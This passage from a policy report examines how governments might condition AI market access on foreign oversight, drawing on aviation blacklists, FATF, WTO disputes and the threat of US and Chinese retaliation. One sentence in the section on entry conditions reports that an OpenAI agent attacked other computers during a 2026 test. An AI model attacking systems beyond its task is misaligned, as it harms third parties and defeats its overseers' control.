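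Port inspections have limited this race. Since 1982 a group of mostly European maritime authorities has inspected foreign ships in port under the Paris Memorandum. It has published white, grey and black lists of flags, based on how often inspectors detain their ships. Ships with badly rated flags get more inspections, and repeat offenders can be refused entry. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have spent years on the white list, so a registry can offer low taxes without accepting dangerous ships.

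Airlines also use aircraft that they or their leasing companies have registered abroad. In March 2022, Bermuda suspended the airworthiness certificates of more than 700 aircraft flown by Russian airlines, because sanctions prevented its inspectors from visiting Russia to check them. Bermuda lost oversight of these aircraft even though it had not been a careless regulator, and the same could happen to an AI regulator if the companies it oversees train their models abroad.

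AI has no equivalent of a ship's flag, which limits what a lenient country can offer developers. Registering a ship in Liberia is valuable to its owner because other countries recognise the ship's papers. A developer that moves to a country with no AI law doesn't gain the right to sell in the EU.

Governments can lower their standards because they fear companies will leave, even if none do. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems in 2026, after years of industry complaints. But it also gave practical reasons, such as member states' delays in setting up assessments, so the postponement is only weak evidence of a race to lower standards.

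### The Brussels effect since 2022

The opposite prediction is that the strictest large market sets the standard for everyone. The law professor Anu Bradford called this the "Brussels effect". According to *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025), she argues that companies often adopt EU rules in other countries too because they can't give up the EU market. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, tentatively predicted this for parts of the AI Act. They thought it especially likely that large American technology companies would change their high-risk systems worldwide, and that other governments would copy some of the rules.

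Whether a company does this depends mainly on two costs. It will follow an EU rule everywhere if

D > E

where D is the cost of keeping a separate version for the EU, and E is the cost of following the rule in the rest of the world, including lost income. Suppose a developer would have to spend $50 million on a separate European model, but only $1 million to apply the EU's safety requirements to the model it sells everywhere. It will sell one model. Now suppose a website can detect European visitors for $100,000 a year, but would lose $5 million in advertising if it stopped tracking everyone else. It will protect only the Europeans.

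Websites have often chosen the second course. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) compared how 525 popular sites treat visitors from different countries. The sites made 50.5 per cent fewer connections to trackers for visitors in Germany and Spain than for visitors outside the EU. Only 28 per cent of the sites showed cookie banners in every country, while many others showed them mainly in the EU. The paper calls this a "Brussels shield" because it protects Europeans but does little for anyone else.

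Three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy in 2023, OpenAI gave users everywhere a way to keep their conversations out of training, though it may have been planning that change anyway. It asked only Italian users to confirm their age.

The main prediction about high-risk systems is still untested, because the rules for them don't apply until December 2027. General-purpose models seem more likely to support the theory, since a provider usually sells the same model everywhere and a safety test done for one market serves them all. But the AI Act can't be the only reason for this testing, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a plan for testing dangerous abilities before it came into force.

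Few governments have copied the EU AI Act so far. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have no binding provisions of their own in the four areas they examined. The Act may spread further through private contracts. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a study of four African countries, describes how European customers can demand audits or evidence of AI governance from suppliers that the Act may not cover directly. A software company in Nairobi might then have to follow some EU rules to keep a client in Munich. The study doesn't show how many companies have changed their practices for this reason.

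### Which entry condition would counter each kind?

The judgements in this table come from a small number of known cases, since nobody counts regulatory arbitrage in AI systematically.

| Kind | How common so far | Most useful entry condition |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the company | Rare | Based on the product |
| Moving the training run | Fairly common to get chips, with no clear case of avoiding safety rules | Based on the product, with a country condition for dangers during training |
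| Serving a strict market from a lax one | Fairly common among small firms and free services | Based on the firm |
| Keeping a product out | Common among large firms, usually for months | None |

If a market-access condition applies to the product, it doesn't matter where the company is based. The condition can also cover training if it sets rules for how the developer makes the model, as the AI Act's copyright duty does. But it is difficult to prove what happened in training. Getty couldn't show where Stability had trained its model, so regulators should require providers to keep training records and hand them over.

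A condition on products doesn't help with a model that the developer never sells. Thieves could steal such a model from a badly guarded data centre, or the model could attack other computers during a test, as an OpenAI agent did in 2026. Someone has to supervise the site where it is trained. A condition based on the host country's oversight, backed by limits on chip exports, could give that country a reason to provide that supervision.

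Authorities in a strict country need a firm they can hold responsible for services that come from abroad. Requiring both a local representative and a local deposit would give them more to act on than a representative alone. Clothoff would probably provide neither, so governments would still have to block it through app stores, payment firms and internet providers. Making market access depend on the home country's oversight would add little, because Clothoff's owners could move to another country with weak oversight more cheaply than the British Virgin Islands could build an AI regulator.

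A regulator doesn't need to respond when a company holds back a product that falls short of the standard. If the company holds back a safe product because it can't tell what the rules require, the regulator can publish clearer guidance and answer questions faster.

A market-access condition based only on a developer's home country could create flags of convenience, which AI has not had so far. If the EU admitted every developer from an approved country, developers would have a reason to move to the most lenient country on the list. That country could then charge for registration, as Liberia does for ships. Governments could prevent this by tying approval to the country where the developer trains its models and employs its engineers, and by continuing to check individual models, as ports still inspect ships flying white-listed flags.

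## What limits do trade law and retaliation set?

A government could probably refuse AI from badly supervised countries without breaking world trade law, as long as it held everyone to the same standard and let careful developers from those countries show that they meet it. Political power sets a tighter limit. Most of the regulators on aviation's lists are in small or poor states, while the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which can both do serious damage to a country that shuts out their companies.

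### What the trade rules require

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has 166 members, including the United States, China and the EU. Its agreement on goods, the GATT, would cover a car with AI inside it, and its agreement on services, the GATS, would cover a chatbot that runs on foreign servers. Nobody has settled which agreement covers downloaded model weights.

Article II of the GATS requires a member to treat similar services from all other members equally. Suppose Japan admits a Canadian chatbot but refuses one from Tavik, the invented developer whose home country has no AI law. Tavik's home government could complain that the two chatbots are alike and compete for the same customers. Japan could answer that they differ because only the Canadian one is supervised.

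The closest case left that question open. Argentina had imposed tougher rules on services from countries that didn't share tax information, and Panama challenged them. In 2016 the WTO's appeals judges threw out the first ruling against Argentina because the lower panel hadn't properly shown that these services were like those from countries that did share the information, but the judges didn't decide whether they were alike.

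Article XVI forbids certain limits on foreign suppliers, but only in sectors a member has promised to open. Many members made such promises for computer services in the 1990s, long before today's chatbots existed.

Article VII lets a member recognise another country's licences or certificates without recognising everyone's. The member must give other countries a fair chance to show that theirs are as good. If the EU accepted South Korea's checks on AI providers, for example, it would have to let Brazil make its case too.

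A measure that breaks these rules can still be legal under Article XIV if it is necessary to protect public order or human life and health, among other aims. The government must not discriminate arbitrarily or use the exception as an excuse for protectionism. A separate article covers essential security interests.

Aviation's lists have largely avoided these tests because an annex to the GATS excludes the right to fly routes from the agreement. Another annex lets governments regulate financial services to keep the financial system sound, but AI has no exemption of its own.

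### US–Shrimp: a ban that failed and then survived

The best-known WTO dispute about judging other countries' regulation concerned sea turtles.

1. In 1989 the United States passed a law against importing shrimp caught in ways that kill turtles. A country could avoid the ban by getting an American certificate, usually by making its trawlers use devices that let turtles escape from the net.
2. The United States first applied the law to 14 countries in and around the Caribbean, which had three years to adapt. In December 1995 an American court ordered the government to apply it worldwide from May 1996, so everyone else had four months.
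3. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. The United States did not openly contest that it had broken the rule against import bans, according to *United States Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products*, a scholarly commentary. It relied on the GATT's exceptions.
4. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals, accepted that protecting turtles was a legitimate aim but ruled against the way the United States had applied the law. Officials had required other countries to adopt essentially the American programme, whatever the conditions in their own waters. The United States lost because it had discriminated between members, according to *Understanding the WTO*, the organisation's own guide.
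5. In 1999 the United States kept the law but changed its guidelines. A country could now get a certificate for any programme "comparable in effectiveness" to the American one. American officials also worked on a turtle agreement with countries around the Indian Ocean.
6. Malaysia complained again and lost. The WTO Appellate Body, in *United States* (2001), held that the new guidelines were flexible enough, as long as the United States kept making serious efforts to reach an agreement. It did not have to conclude one, because then any country in the talks could have vetoed the ban.

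The second ruling strengthens the case for rating other countries' AI regulators, because it allows a government to make access to its market depend on a foreign regulatory programme, even if it chose the standard by itself. But Malaysia had never applied for a certificate, so the judges approved the guidelines without seeing how American officials would treat a Malaysian application.

### US–Gambling: a ban on an online service

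The second dispute is closer to AI in subject because it concerned a service delivered over the internet. Companies in Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state with about 100,000 people, took bets from Americans, which three US federal laws prohibited. Antigua complained to the WTO in 2003, and the WTO Appellate Body ruled in 2005, in three main steps.

1. It found that the United States had promised to open its market to gambling services. The Americans said that they had never meant to, but the judges read a promise about "other recreational services" as including it. A complete ban on remote betting therefore broke Article XVI, because it limited the number of suppliers to zero.
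2. It accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals or public order. The United States did not have to hold talks with Antigua first.
3. It still ruled against the United States, because another American law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. The United States had not shown that it applied its prohibitions equally to foreign and domestic companies.

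For AI, the first step means that an old promise about data processing might cover chatbots. It also means that rules can break the services agreement even if they treat foreign and domestic companies alike, as Gould warned in a briefing for a Canadian think tank. A government that banned a dangerous kind of chatbot for everyone might still need the exception for public order or for life and health.

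A legal victory can be worth little to a small country. After Antigua won, the United States did not change its laws to comply. In 2007 arbitrators let Antigua retaliate by suspending its protection of American copyrights and patents, but only up to $21 million a year, far less than the $3.4 billion it had asked for.

### What an AI list would need

Both rulings accepted the measure's aim but faulted how the United States had applied it. A government could therefore avoid most of these faults by designing its list carefully.

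| What went wrong | How an AI list could repeat it | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| The US demanded essentially its own turtle programme | Requiring a copy of the EU AI Act | Accept any system that finds and corrects dangerous models about as well |
| It refused shrimp caught with the approved device if the country had no certificate | Refusing a well-tested model because of its developer's home country | Let the developer prove that its model is safe |
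| It gave some countries more time and technical help than others | Giving allies longer to reform | Offer everyone the same notice and comparable help |
| It negotiated seriously only with some countries | Agreeing standards with allies, then listing the rest | Offer talks to every country the list affects |
| It gave rejected countries no hearing, written reasons or appeal | Letting a closed committee decide | Provide all of these, as the EU does in part for banned airlines |
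| It couldn't show that its betting ban covered domestic companies | Testing foreign models but not domestic ones | Apply the same tests at home |

A country list would still have to be "necessary", and a complainant could point to a less restrictive measure that would work as well, most obviously testing each model. A small country without testers could reply that it cannot do this, but the EU would find that harder to argue because its AI Office can already evaluate general-purpose models.

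The IAIO proposal would also need changes, because shutting out countries that nobody has assessed resembles the 1998 version of the shrimp ban, unless a developer from such a country could get its own approval.

A government could also invoke the security article, which lets a WTO member act as it considers necessary, but mainly in connection with military supplies, nuclear materials, or war and other emergencies in international relations. WTO panels have insisted on checking whether such an emergency exists. In 2022 they rejected the American security defence for tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the United States said that WTO panels had no authority to judge its security. Weak AI testing in a friendly country is very unlikely to qualify as an emergency.

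### Rulings without an appeals body

A WTO panel can still hear a complaint, but the losing side can stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members because the United States has blocked all new appointments. Since 11 December 2019, the WTO has not guaranteed a binding decision with a right of appeal, according to EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026).

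In November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed filling the vacancies. It was the 102nd such proposal, and the United States refused again. The United States argues that the judges invented rights and obligations governments never agreed to, and has listed 56 examples, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). A solution doesn't look close. The WTO's ministerial conference in March reduced dispute settlement reform to a "footnote", according to *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* (Lari-Williams, 2026).

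In February 2026, after China won a panel ruling against American tax credits for clean energy, the United States itself appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases because the United States keeps it empty (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

Some WTO members, including the EU and China but not the United States, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. If the EU put China on an AI list, China could therefore get a binding ruling. If the EU listed the United States, the United States could win before a panel, but the EU could keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. The EU has already made such an appeal in a dispute with Indonesia, which is also outside the arbitration arrangement.

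Trade law therefore limits a list most when both the country that runs it and the country on it accept arbitration. It may also affect countries that nobody can force to comply, because a government can more easily persuade others to join its list if it can show that the list would pass the tests in the two rulings.

### If the United States or China fell below the standard

If a standard required countries to mandate tests for dangerous abilities, a fair assessor might have to blacklist both the United States and China. The United States has no federal law that requires developers to test their most capable models, and China's binding rules on generative AI mostly concern political content.

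Few countries could bear the consequences of acting on that. A country that refused both American and Chinese AI would lose access to nearly all the most capable models, and its companies would have to compete with foreign rivals that still used them.

The governments that run the list would find it easier to overlook the failure, or to write the standard so that both countries passed. The second option would be harder for outsiders to notice and would weaken the standard for everyone.

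### Do existing lists spare the powerful?

FATF has listed some influential countries, but never a member of the G7, which created it. For example, it grey-listed Turkey from 2021 to 2024, the United Arab Emirates from 2022 to 2024 and South Africa from 2023 to 2025. Its first blacklist, in 2000, included Russia, which came off in 2002 and then joined FATF. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, but it hasn't put Russia on either of its current lists, despite Ukraine's repeated requests.

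The American case is less clear evidence of political favour than critics sometimes suggest. In 2016 FATF's evaluators found that the United States failed four of the 40 Recommendations outright, including one on identifying who really owns companies, and gave it the lowest rating on one of the eleven outcomes. That was well below the number of bad ratings that triggers a review, so the published rules were enough to spare the United States. The rules may be too lenient, since they let good police work offset a large gap such as anonymous companies.

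The EU's list of tax havens gives stronger evidence of favouritism. The list, published since 2017, excludes EU members, though Luxembourg, Ireland and the Netherlands have all helped multinationals avoid tax. In 2021 the European Parliament complained that the listed jurisdictions accounted for less than 2 per cent of the tax revenue governments lose worldwide. That figure came from a campaign group's estimates, but even a large error would leave the share small.

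The EU has listed American Samoa and Guam partly because they had not joined an international convention on sharing tax information, either themselves or through the United States. Only the federal government can ratify a treaty for them. The United States had not ratified the updated convention either, but the EU accepted separate US agreements with member states instead and left the country off the list.

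Open pressure has also worked. In February 2019 the European Commission proposed a list of 23 places with weak controls on money laundering, which included Saudi Arabia and four American territories. The US Treasury told American banks to ignore it, and Saudi Arabia lobbied against it. Three weeks later the EU's member states unanimously rejected the list. They objected that the Commission's process had not been transparent. That criticism may have been fair, but they had been much less troubled by earlier lists of weaker countries.

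### Retaliation over digital rules

More recent American pressure on the EU's digital rules suggests how the United States might retaliate if it were listed. In August 2025 President Trump threatened to impose tariffs and limit chip exports to countries that taxed or regulated American technology companies. In December the US Trade Representative named European companies that might face restrictions in return, including the AI developer Mistral.

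In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on imports from EU countries that planned new taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* that members of Congress urged the president in July to investigate the EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 301 allows tariffs against foreign practices that burden American business.

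Two days later, on 23 July, the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. It found that Google had favoured its own services in search results and restricted what app developers could tell users about cheaper offers elsewhere. The US Trade Representative said the fine "creates uncertainty" for the EU-US trade deal (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, 2026). The next day, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and promised a Section 301 investigation (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026).

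This kind of retaliation can hurt people who have nothing to do with technology. Trump had already threatened 100 per cent tariffs on French wine and champagne over France's digital tax. A trade specialist quoted in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026) expected European exporters in unrelated industries to suffer most from a Section 301 case. A Bordeaux winemaker might then lose American customers because of a decision about Google or a chatbot.

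None of these threats directly concerned the AI Act. But in October the Trade Representative's office was examining whether the EU's carbon import tax harmed American producers, according to Law360's *USTR Probes EU Carbon Tax's Impact On US Trade*. That tax depends on how foreign companies make their goods, much as an AI list would depend on how foreign governments supervise developers.

Threats of retaliation have not stopped the Commission from acting. It fined Google after a year of such threats, and the AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn. Ordering a leading American model off the market would be much harder, and the Commission has not yet tried.

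### China's leverage

The United States has also held back for fear of retaliation. In 2025 the interagency panel approved Entity List decisions on DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies, but the Commerce Department had still not published them by June 2026. The department had added no one to the list since October, the longest gap in more than ten years, according to *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action*, a Reuters report in Malay Mail.

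The United States delayed listing the companies even though a panel had already approved the listings, so the delay doesn't prove that officials doubted their evidence. Some of the companies had allegedly supplied Russian drones that came down in Poland. Reuters' sources said the official in charge of export controls wanted to avoid raising tensions with China, which dominates the supply of rare earth minerals that carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. If the United States hesitates to list firms like these, a smaller country would probably hesitate even more to list China for poor AI testing.

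China could also use access to its models as leverage. AsiaOne's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that in June and July 2026 the commerce ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The talks covered closed and open models, including some not yet released. Officials had not settled the scope, and the limits might apply only to future models.

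In May, Chinese legal experts outlined one possible system. Basic open-source tools would need only registration, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China or go unpublished.

If China adopted limits like these for all foreign countries, those countries would give up little by refusing the same models. If it exempted friendly countries, it could punish those that blacklisted it by withholding future models. A foreign government would then have to weigh the danger of an unsafe model against losing later ones its companies might want.

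American models can become unavailable just as suddenly. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. The government later lifted the restriction on Fable. The episode showed that a government could cut other countries off from a leading model at very short notice, although it had nothing to do with foreign AI rules.

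### Judging firms and acting together

Governments can reduce these costs by judging firms instead of countries, or by acting as a coalition. A decision about one provider doesn't imply that its home country's whole system has failed, and customers can switch to another provider from the same country. Retaliating against a coalition is more expensive, because tariffs on ten economies raise more prices in the retaliating country than tariffs on one.

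The expected cost to each country that refuses AI from a powerful state is roughly

A + q × T

where A is the value of the AI it gives up, q is the chance of retaliation, and T is the damage that retaliation would do. In this invented example, one provider in the powerful state is dangerous, and refusing it would prevent $1.5 billion of harm a year in each country.

| Decision | AI given up (A) | Chance of retaliation (q) | Damage (T) | Expected cost |
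|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country lists the whole state | $6 billion | 50% | $8 billion | $10 billion |
| One country refuses the provider | $0.5 billion | 20% | $8 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Ten countries refuse the provider together | $0.5 billion | 5% | $8 billion | $0.9 billion |

Only the joint decision is worthwhile, and only if the chance of retaliation is below 12.5 per cent. Trump's response to the Google fine suggests the real chance could be higher. The Commission fined one firm on behalf of 27 countries, and he still threatened the whole EU.

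Size does seem to help, though. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. France had faced similar threats since 2019 and was still charging its tax in July 2026. Canada sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States, while France is much less dependent and negotiates trade as part of a bloc. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered, but either explanation suggests that a country that depends heavily on American trade should not start an AI list alone.

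Judging firms rather than countries can also divide the opposition in the powerful state. If market access depends on safety tests, an American developer that passes them gains customers when a careless domestic rival has to leave the market. If the United States itself is blacklisted, both companies have the same reason to ask for tariffs.

A coalition would have to plan for threats against its weaker members. A large state can threaten one member's wine or car exports and offer to drop the threat if that member leaves. The members could agree in advance to share the losses or respond together. An EU law has allowed joint measures against economic coercion since 2023. Such an agreement would be hardest to keep if the large state restricted supplies of chips or advanced models, because the other members might have none to spare.

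## Is it fair to shut out countries with weak regulators?

Large countries can retaliate against a blacklist with tariffs. Small and poor ones mostly have to argue that it is unfair, and on some points they are right. Blocking AI from a country with weak oversight can be fair if its careful developers have another way to enter the market and its government gets help to reform, but denying that country access to AI is much harder to justify.

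### Two kinds of exclusion

A government can refuse a country's AI products, much as the EU refuses Nepal's airlines. It can also refuse to supply the country with chips, models or AI services, as the United States does with some advanced chips for China. People often confuse these measures, but Trager and colleagues describe them separately, as an import ban and export limits, so a group of governments could adopt one without the other.

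For most poor countries the second would be far worse. Take an invented African country whose economy produces $20 billion a year and whose software firms sell $5 million of AI products abroad. If every foreign market refused those products, the country would lose at most $5 million a year in sales. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has estimated that AI could make sub-Saharan Africa's economy about 4 per cent larger over the next decade under the right conditions, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report. For this country, that would be worth

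$20 billion × 0.04 = $800 million a year

by the end of the decade. A country without access would not lose all of this, because people could still download models that developers had already published. But losing even a tenth of it would cost 16 times as much as the import ban.

An import ban like the one in the IAIO plan can also hurt firms outside the country it targets. If China were uncertified, a Kenyan firm that built its software on a Chinese open-weight model could lose its foreign customers, even if Kenya's own oversight was excellent. A narrower ban, limited to products that contain an uncertified country's model, would still apply to this firm's software.

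### Who writes the standard?

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects similar demands from South Africa and others. The objection is that rich countries would write a standard they already met, then punish everybody else for failing it.

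The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, from the UN's trade and development agency (UNCTAD), lists seven international initiatives on AI: the OECD principles, the G20 principles, the Global Partnership on AI's declaration, the G7's Hiroshima Process, the Bletchley and Seoul summit declarations, and a Council of Europe treaty. G7 members lead most of this work, and 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, belong to none of the seven.

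Most of these initiatives are statements of principle, and none sets rules on who may sell AI where, so the 118 countries have lost little so far. They would lose much more if a group of governments made compliance with one of these initiatives a condition for market access.

Leaving countries out can also make a standard worse. UNCTAD warns that rules written without the countries that supply AI's raw materials and much of its low-paid labour may ignore damage from mining and poor working conditions. Safety tests could have similar gaps. For example, a standard that relied on the AI judges from the joint tests would protect English speakers better than Kiswahili speakers.

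The UN has since created a forum that every country can join. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise and wider effects, the gaps between countries in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. But the meeting did not produce a safety standard, and none of these areas of agreement gives inspectors a way to test a model.

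Governments did not agree on basic principles. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law in their statements, while the Group of 77 and China, which represents most developing countries, did not mention human rights. Access to AI was the most common theme. The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, is supposed to work towards common understandings, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

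A smaller group may write a standard first. In September, Finland and Norway launched an appeal for testing before release, common standards and possibly a new international institution. The Norwegian government says 22 leaders supported it at the launch.

Aviation's standards also began without most of the countries that now follow them. Much of Africa was still under colonial rule when governments negotiated the Chicago Convention in 1944. A test that finds dangerous AI models is useful no matter who wrote it. But countries that joined ICAO later gained a say in its standards, and an AI body could give its later members a say too. Trager and colleagues propose giving board seats to states both with and without leading AI developers.

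Wider participation could also weaken the standard. Nigeria's vice-president told the General Assembly that his country would not surrender its technological future to "paranoia", and Argentina's president promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively. Governments with these views might accept only light testing.

### Careful firms under weak regulators

The African Airlines Association (AFRAA) complained in April 2010 that 13 of the 17 countries affected by the EU's airline blacklist were African, and that the list covered 111 African airlines (Centre for Aviation's *African Airlines Association protests against latest EU blacklist* (2010)). AFRAA called the bans on whole countries unfair and anti-competitive (FlightGlobal's *AFRAA condemns Europe's 'unfair' African blacklisting*). More than four-fifths of the airlines now on the list are there because of their country's regulator.

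AFRAA cited LAM, Mozambique's national carrier, as an airline that had been treated unfairly. AFRAA said LAM had never had an accident, though the EU was worried about the maintenance of its long-distance Boeing 767s, according to ATC News' *African aviation news update*. But crashes are so rare that an inspector can learn little from a clean record about whether the airline will do the next repair properly.

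The EU's original ban on Kyrgyz airlines shows why it sometimes judges the regulator instead of individual airlines. The Times of Central Asia reports that European experts visited Kyrgyzstan in September 2006 and found that most of the airlines they inspected held Kyrgyz certificates but had their main business in another country. If the EU had banned only those airlines, their owners could have started new ones under the same regulator.

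The case for country bans is weaker for AI than for aviation. Hardly any developers are known to have moved to escape AI rules, and a foreign regulator can test a model's weights directly. A given set of weights also doesn't wear out, so it doesn't need the maintenance checks that an airliner does. A country's oversight matters more for what testing the finished model can't show, such as how well the developer protects its weights from theft.

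### The cost of reform

AFRAA admitted that Africa needed to improve its air safety, but it wanted help instead of a blacklist. It asked the EU to copy Safe Skies for Africa, an American programme that trained staff and improved infrastructure, according to Centre for Aviation's *AFRAA responds to EU list of airlines banned from European airspace*.

The same reform is a much heavier burden for a poor government. Suppose a competent AI regulator costs $10 million a year. That is 0.001 per cent of a $1 trillion government budget, but 0.5 per cent of a $2 billion one. The poorer government may have to take the money from hospitals or schools. A listing can also reduce the country's income just when it needs to pay for the reform, as FATF's grey list seems to have done in many developing economies.

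Most poor countries may not need such a regulator to protect other countries, because they host no leading developer or large data centre. A fair standard would require more of countries that host more of the dangerous work. Ghana could then meet it with a few basic laws, while the United States would need inspectors who could examine the most advanced models.

### Losing access to AI

Dunya News reports that the World Bank has said AI could bring developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they close gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. That is far more optimistic than the IMF's 4 per cent, and it depends on large improvements that have little to do with AI rules, since being allowed to buy chips would not help a clinic that has no electricity.

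Still, few countries could replace foreign AI with their own. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips used for AI. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's large AI clusters, and China has about 15 per cent.

Pakistan's foreign minister said he took seriously the calls to slow the most advanced AI, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". CSIS, writing about the middle tier of the American chip rule, warned that countries would resent being told they were not allowed to try.

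How strong this objection is depends on what suppliers withhold.

| What suppliers withhold | What the country could lose | What danger this could reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted services | Most everyday uses in clinics, schools and offices | Some misuse, though the provider can already cut off individual users |
| Small numbers of chips | Local research and models adapted to local languages | Some misuse, such as retraining a model to remove its safeguards |
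| Large clusters of chips | A data-centre industry and the chance to train advanced models | Unsupervised training of a dangerous model |
| Weights of closed models | More control over its data and over how it uses the models | Theft of the weights from a badly guarded data centre |

Weak oversight is a good reason to withhold large chip clusters and closed model weights from a country, but not to cut off hosted services. A nurse in Kinshasa who uses a chatbot to check a drug dose doesn't need the model's weights or thousands of chips.

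The price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in about two years, but Gomes argues that cheaper hosted services still leave countries dependent on foreign companies. The provider also handles the country's data and can cut off the service. Open-weight models give users more control, but people can also remove the models' safeguards.

### Safety as a cover for protectionism

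AFRAA called European airlines the "ultimate beneficiaries" of the EU list. It said they readily took over the traffic of banned African rivals, according to ATC News' *Aviation news update*. Sources in Brussels replied that safety was the only motive, eTurboNews reported. In a survey published by the European Commission in June 2026, 75 per cent of Europeans trusted the EU to update the list without political or economic influence, though they are not the people whose airlines it bans.

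Some of the bans did little to protect European airlines, because the Philippine and Kyrgyz airlines had little or no business in Europe. AFRAA's complaint is more plausible on routes where African and European airlines compete. Researchers could test it by checking whether the EU treats similar safety faults more harshly when a European airline would benefit.

AI companies have at times openly wanted restrictions on foreign rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly pushed for limits on Chinese models. The United States lets its own companies equip data centres in Malaysia on easier terms than it gives Malaysian companies, and existing lists have tended to spare powerful states. A particular safety concern may still be valid, since a restriction can protect the public and help a domestic company at the same time, but this record is a good reason not to take a government's word that a restriction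 is about safety.

### FATF's relief for poor countries

In October 2024, FATF (2024) changed its criteria to put less pressure on the least developed countries, a UN category for the poorest and most vulnerable economies. It now prioritizes reviews of its own members, most high-income countries, and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets, double the earlier threshold. It reviews a least developed country only if it agrees that the country poses a significant risk, and can then allow two years for progress instead of one.

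FATF expected the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries it listed in the next round of evaluations. There is little evidence yet on whether the change will do so, because countries evaluated in the previous round kept joining the list. About a week after the announcement, FATF grey-listed Angola, one of the least developed countries, along with Algeria, Côte d'Ivoire and Lebanon (Regulation Tomorrow (2024)).

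The reform also did little about rich countries. Tom Keatinge of the British think tank RUSI said in its *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024) that FATF should apply higher standards to international financial centres that facilitate illicit money.

An AI list could similarly exempt the least developed countries, but it would need FATF's exception for significant risks. Otherwise a developer could build a large data centre in an exempt country and train a dangerous model there.

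### Technical help: the Kyrgyz case

ICAO's auditors found two significant safety concerns in Kyrgyzstan in 2016. ICAO's *Another “No Country Left Behind” success* describes the help that followed. ICAO organised 11 missions to the country from February 2017 to May 2019. Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States lent experts, and training centres in France, Britain and Singapore offered free courses. Fifteen Kyrgyz inspectors received training, and the regulator got more money and hired new staff.

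The two concerns were resolved, and Kyrgyzstan's audit score for licensing and aircraft operations rose from about 65 to 72 per cent. The work took ICAO's regional staff only 71 working days, though that figure excludes the donors' time and the Kyrgyz government's spending.

The EU kept its ban for another seven years. Kyrgyzstan still had to revise its aviation code and make every airline qualify again. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the number of active airline certificates fell from 21 to eight, according to The Times of Central Asia. When the EU committee met in May, the country had closed 19 of the 23 observations from the EU's last visit and seven of its 12 recommendations. The EU therefore did not require Kyrgyzstan to fix every problem, but outside help alone had not been enough.

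AI regulators would probably find such help harder to get, because few governments have experts to lend. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* reports that participants in a meeting linked to the UN Dialogue called financing the largest and least-discussed part of the AI divide, and that they did not want safety expertise concentrated in the West.

### Inspectors for countries that have none

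Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO inspect firms for governments that ask it to. A small country could then avoid building its own technical agency, though it would still have to punish firms that broke the rules.

Nobody has tried sharing a regulator across countries for AI. The nearest aviation example is discouraging, since the FAA put all six states that share the Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority in Category 2. Sharing a regulator can save money, but if the regulator doesn't meet the required standards, every country that depends on it can lose access at once.

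The IAIO plan would also treat countries unequally. A firm in a small country might have to admit international inspectors, while the leading American developers would deal only with their own government. This exception may be necessary to protect the developers' secrets, but smaller countries could reasonably ask why they should accept closer international inspection than the countries where the most dangerous models are built.

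### Exemptions and hearings

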